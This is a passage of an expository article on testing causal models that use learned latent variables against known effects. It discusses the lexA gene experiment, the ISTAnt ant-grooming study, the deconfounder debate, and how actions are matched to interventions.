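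The lawn example shows the same problem with categories. Suppose a network infers the season from photographs and is right on 90% of days, with errors unrelated to the weather or the sprinkler. A rain gauge ran for only part of the period, so rain can be used as a check but not to adjust the whole record. Without adjustment, the sprinkler appears to change the probability of rain by −0.36. Adjusting for the inferred season leaves −0.17, almost half of the bias, even though the inferred season is usually right. The estimated effect on wetness rises from 0.42 to 0.52, still short of the true 0.6. The remaining error in the control (rain) is about twice the error in the target (wetness), so the size of one is not a direct measure of the size of the other.

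### Hiding a known gene

A related test is to hide a known cause from an algorithm and see whether the algorithm can infer it. In *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition*, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken did this with the genes that repair DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, using the levels of eight proteins in 60 samples. They withheld one gene, lexA, because biologists had already established that it is linked to the other seven.

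The method relies on variables with a shared hidden cause remaining dependent no matter which other recorded variables we hold fixed. An ordinary search algorithm therefore draws arrows between nearly all of them. The method searches for these dense groups, adds a latent cause to each, and keeps it if this shortens the description of the data. On the bacterial data, it inferred one latent cause with five of lexA's seven known links. Two competing methods also found signs of confounding, but only between pairs of genes, and could not show that the pairs shared a single cause.

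This is good evidence that the inferred variable plays lexA's role in the network, considering that the sample was small and the relationships violate the method's assumption of linearity. But Kaltenpoth and Vreeken compared only links, not effect sizes. Under their theorem, the effects of a latent cause can be identified only up to scale and sign. The theorem also requires strong conditions, including that each latent cause directly affects at least four recorded variables. A quantitative test could compare the ratios of lexA's inferred effects on different genes with ratios from laboratory experiments.

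Some algorithms can detect a false assumption without using known effects. Li and Liu (2025), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations*, assume that every latent variable has at least two "pure children", variables that it alone directly causes and whose own descendants each have only one direct cause. They prove that their algorithm can signal an error when this assumption is false, instead of returning a wrong graph. The guarantee concerns that assumption in a linear model with non-normal noise, and doesn't establish whether a variable that the algorithm labels "consumer interest" has the known effects of consumer interest.

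### The ant-grooming experiment

In the examples so far, the latent variable was a cause of both the treatment and the outcome. It can also be the outcome itself, recorded only indirectly in images or video. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, created the ISTAnt dataset to test whether networks can measure such an outcome well enough for causal analysis. They put one of two kinds of microparticle, chosen at random, on one ant in a group of three and filmed how the other two groomed it. Experts labelled the grooming in 44 ten-minute videos in a blind procedure.

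Because the treatment was assigned at random, the difference in labelled grooming between the two treatments estimates the causal effect without adjustment for confounders. A network that receives only the video should reproduce this known effect. The difference is small, about 20 seconds of grooming per video, or 3.3% of the time.

The error in the estimated effect depends on how a network's mistakes are distributed:

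effect bias = average error under treatment 1 − average error under treatment 0.

If the network overestimates grooming equally in both groups, the errors cancel. In the worst case they add up, and the bias equals the overall error rate divided by the share of videos in the smaller group. For a network with 95% accuracy and equal groups, the worst-case bias is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, three times the true effect.

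Cadei and colleagues also found large biases in practice. They trained 6,480 models, and even among those with a balanced accuracy above 95%, the estimated effect could be wrong by as much as 50% in either direction. They then compared ways of choosing a model when only a few videos have labels. The known effect was a better guide than accuracy, though far from a perfect one. Across 1,620 models, the size of the effect bias on all videos had a rank correlation of −0.32 with accuracy on the validation videos and 0.56 with the effect bias on those videos. In the most realistic setting, the model with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18%, while the model that best reproduced the effect on the validation videos underestimated it by 11%.

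Rounding the predictions made the estimates worse. Suppose a model correctly gives every frame a 40% probability of grooming under one treatment and 30% under the other. The averages differ by 10 percentage points. If the analyst first rounds each prediction to "grooming" or "no grooming", they all become "no grooming" and the estimated effect is zero.

Yao and colleagues trained another 2,400 classifiers on the ISTAnt videos and considered only those with an accuracy above 80%. They applied T-MEX by testing whether each classifier's predicted label still depended on the treatment once the expert's label was known. The classifiers that failed, meaning their predictions still depended on the treatment, had a larger effect bias on average than those that passed (p = 0.0047). The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the classifiers were not independent and shared the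 same videos and pretrained network. But the result agrees with the formula above, in which errors that depend on the treatment do not cancel.

A classifier can pass this test and still give the wrong effect size. Suppose it detects 90% of real grooming and wrongly reports grooming in 5% of the other frames, at the same rates under both treatments. Its predictions then depend on the treatment only through the real grooming, so it should pass, but the estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 times the true one. The analyst cannot detect this shrinkage with a known effect of zero, because 0.85 × 0 is 0. Detecting it requires a known effect that is not zero, or enough labels to estimate the two error rates and correct for them.

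In *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a similar ant experiment with different treatments, lighting and nests, then applied them to the ISTAnt videos. They did not train on the ISTAnt labels, but compared each estimated effect with the one calculated from those labels. For each combination of training method and pretrained network, they reported only the model with the smallest effect bias on the reference data, so the results do not describe typical models. Networks trained in the standard way consistently underestimated the effect or missed it, and sometimes got its sign wrong.

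A network may learn shortcuts from the first experiment. For example, it may recognise a dish by the pen marks on its floor and predict little grooming because the ants in that dish happened to groom little. The 2025 method weights the training examples so that grooming no longer correlates with the treatment or the setting. Recognising the dish then no longer helps the network predict grooming. With all five pretrained networks, this method gave confidence intervals that overlapped enough with the interval from the expert labels for the researchers to count them as correct.

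The same method was less reliable on synthetic images of coloured digits with a known effect. When the new data differed moderately from the training data and the effect was linear, the method reduced the average bias from 0.86 to 0.14. When the differences violated the method's assumptions, the bias fell only from 1.05 to 0.75. On data like the training data, it increased the bias from 0.00 to 0.10.

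Cadei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify that the required conditions hold in a new experiment without labels. Known effects could provide a partial check. For instance, a researcher could give two randomly chosen groups of ants the same particles and film them in differently marked dishes. If the marks do not affect the ants, any clear difference in predicted grooming must come from the network. This comparison needs no labels, but it would reveal only shortcuts that involve the marks.

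### The deconfounder

The ant networks learned from expert labels, at least in a similar experiment. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, by Yixin Wang and David Blei, proposes the deconfounder, which infers a latent confounder without labels when one outcome has many possible causes. In an example from Wang's *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models* (2020), a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. The type of film may influence both the cast and the revenue. If it does and nobody recorded it, it is a latent confounder.

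The analyst first fits a factor model to the casts, which uses a few latent variables to explain why certain actors tend to appear together. The analyst then runs a predictive check by hiding part of the casts and testing whether the model predicts the hidden part well. If it does, the analyst treats the inferred latent variables as a substitute confounder and adjusts for them when estimating each actor's effect on revenue.

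The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one cause. If a scandal kept a single actor out of a film and also reduced its revenue, the factor model could not detect it, because the scandal would not show up in the correlations between actors.

Alexander D'Amour objected that this information is not enough to determine the effects in general, and gave counterexamples. A small linear case shows the difficulty. Suppose there are four causes, each equal to Z plus independent noise, where Z and the noise have variance 1. The outcome is

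Y = β (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) + γZ + noise.

The best estimate of Z from the causes is 0.2 (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄), so a regression of Y on the causes gives each one a coefficient of β + 0.2γ. The three models below all give a coefficient of 0.5 and the same unexplained variance.

| True effect of each cause, β | Effect of the confounder, γ | Noise variance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
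| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

If all the variables are normally distributed, the three models imply exactly the same distribution of causes and outcome, so more data would not distinguish them. The predictive check would not either, because it uses only the causes, which have the same distribution in all three models. Adjusting for the substitute confounder doesn't help in this case, because the substitute is a multiple of the sum of the causes and a linear regression cannot separate its effect from theirs.

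With m causes, the confounder shifts each coefficient by γ/(m + 1), so the error in each one shrinks as m grows and is only 0.01γ for 99 causes. But an ordinary regression on all the causes has the same benefit without a factor model. And in the estimated effect of changing all the causes together, the errors add up to mγ/(m + 1), which approaches γ as m grows.

A known effect can resolve the ambiguity. If an experiment has shown that one of the four causes has an effect of 0.3, only the second model in the table remains possible. When the causes have different effects, and provided the linear model is right, one known effect determines γ and therefore all the other effects. A second known effect can then test the result.

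Elizabeth Ogburn and colleagues objected to the theory behind the deconfounder. A factor model succeeds if the causes are independent of one another once we know the substitute confounder. But removing confounding requires the causes to be independent of the outcomes that would have occurred under other settings of the causes. Ogburn and colleagues argued that Wang and Blei had wrongly inferred the second kind of independence from the first, and gave counterexamples.

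Wang and Blei replied that the counterexamples did not satisfy the assumptions of their theorems, and restated the assumption about single-cause confounders more precisely. Wang describes several sets of conditions under which the deconfounder gives unbiased estimates, one of which treats some of the causes as proxies for the hidden confounder. The theorems and the criticism are compatible. The method can work under strong enough assumptions, but a good fit to the causes cannot establish those assumptions, because some of them concern the outcome.

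Wang also developed a version that infers the confounder from several negative controls instead of several causes. Negative controls are outcomes that the treatment is known not to affect, so correlations between them are evidence of another shared cause. The inferred variable helps only with confounders that also affect the outcome of interest. Wang shows that this approach generalises the synthetic control method, which might compare a region that changed a law with a weighted combination of regions that did not.

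Controls used to build a learned variable can't also test it. Suppose the learned variable in the worked example is the average of two negative controls, each equal to Z plus its own noise. After adjustment for this average, the treatment's apparent effect on each control is exactly zero, because the two effects must sum to zero when the average is held fixed, and they are equal by symmetry. Yet the average has an R² of only 0.67 for Z, and the estimated effect on Y is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A third control of the same kind, left out of the average, would show an apparent effect of 0.25 and reveal the problem.

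### Matching actions to interventions

Known effects are usually the effects of actions, such as turning on a sprinkler by hand, whereas a causal model predicts the effects of interventions. Testing the model therefore requires deciding which intervention each action corresponds to. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that a careless choice can make a causal model impossible to refute.

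Their example has two normally distributed variables, A and B, with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. Two causal models fit these data perfectly:

```
A causes B:   A = noise with variance 1      B = A + noise with variance 1
B causes A:   B = noise with variance 2      A = 0.5 B + noise with variance 0.5
```

If someone sets B to 5, the models make different predictions for A. In the first model, A keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. In the second, A has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. An experiment should therefore distinguish them.

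In the paper's imagined dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to set B to 5. Omar's first attempt leaves B varying, so Sofia rightly asks for another. His second attempt sets B to 5 but also sets A to 1, and Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A keeps its original distribution, and Sofia declares the prediction confirmed.

Sofia's test was circular because she counted an attempt as an intervention on B alone only if A stayed the same, which was the prediction under test. Someone who believes that B causes A could explain the third result equally well by saying that Omar had intervened on both variables. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we use a model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions count, every model that fits the observational data also counts as correct about interventions. They also prove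 that several attractive requirements for matching actions to interventions together force this circularity. They describe five alternatives that avoid it, so experiments can refute causal models once the researcher restricts which actions count.

Identifiability under ordinary conditions does not guarantee correct predictions about actions, because it does not determine which action would set the learned variable. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a variable learned from photographs of the lawn equals the season, up to scale. Painting the grass brown would change the learned variable but not the season. Moving the lawn into a heated greenhouse would change the temperature, but also the light and the rain. Each action could affect the sprinkler and the wetness of the lawn differently, but a model with one variable called "season" makes only one prediction for setting it.

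Effects between recorded variables are easier to use because the action is usually clear, such as opening a valve or giving a patient a drug. Before seeing the model's prediction for each probe, the analyst should write down the action, the variable it is meant to set and the variables it is meant to leave unchanged. If the model fails to predict the effect, the analyst may suspect that the action also changed something else, but needs evidence for this other than the failed prediction.
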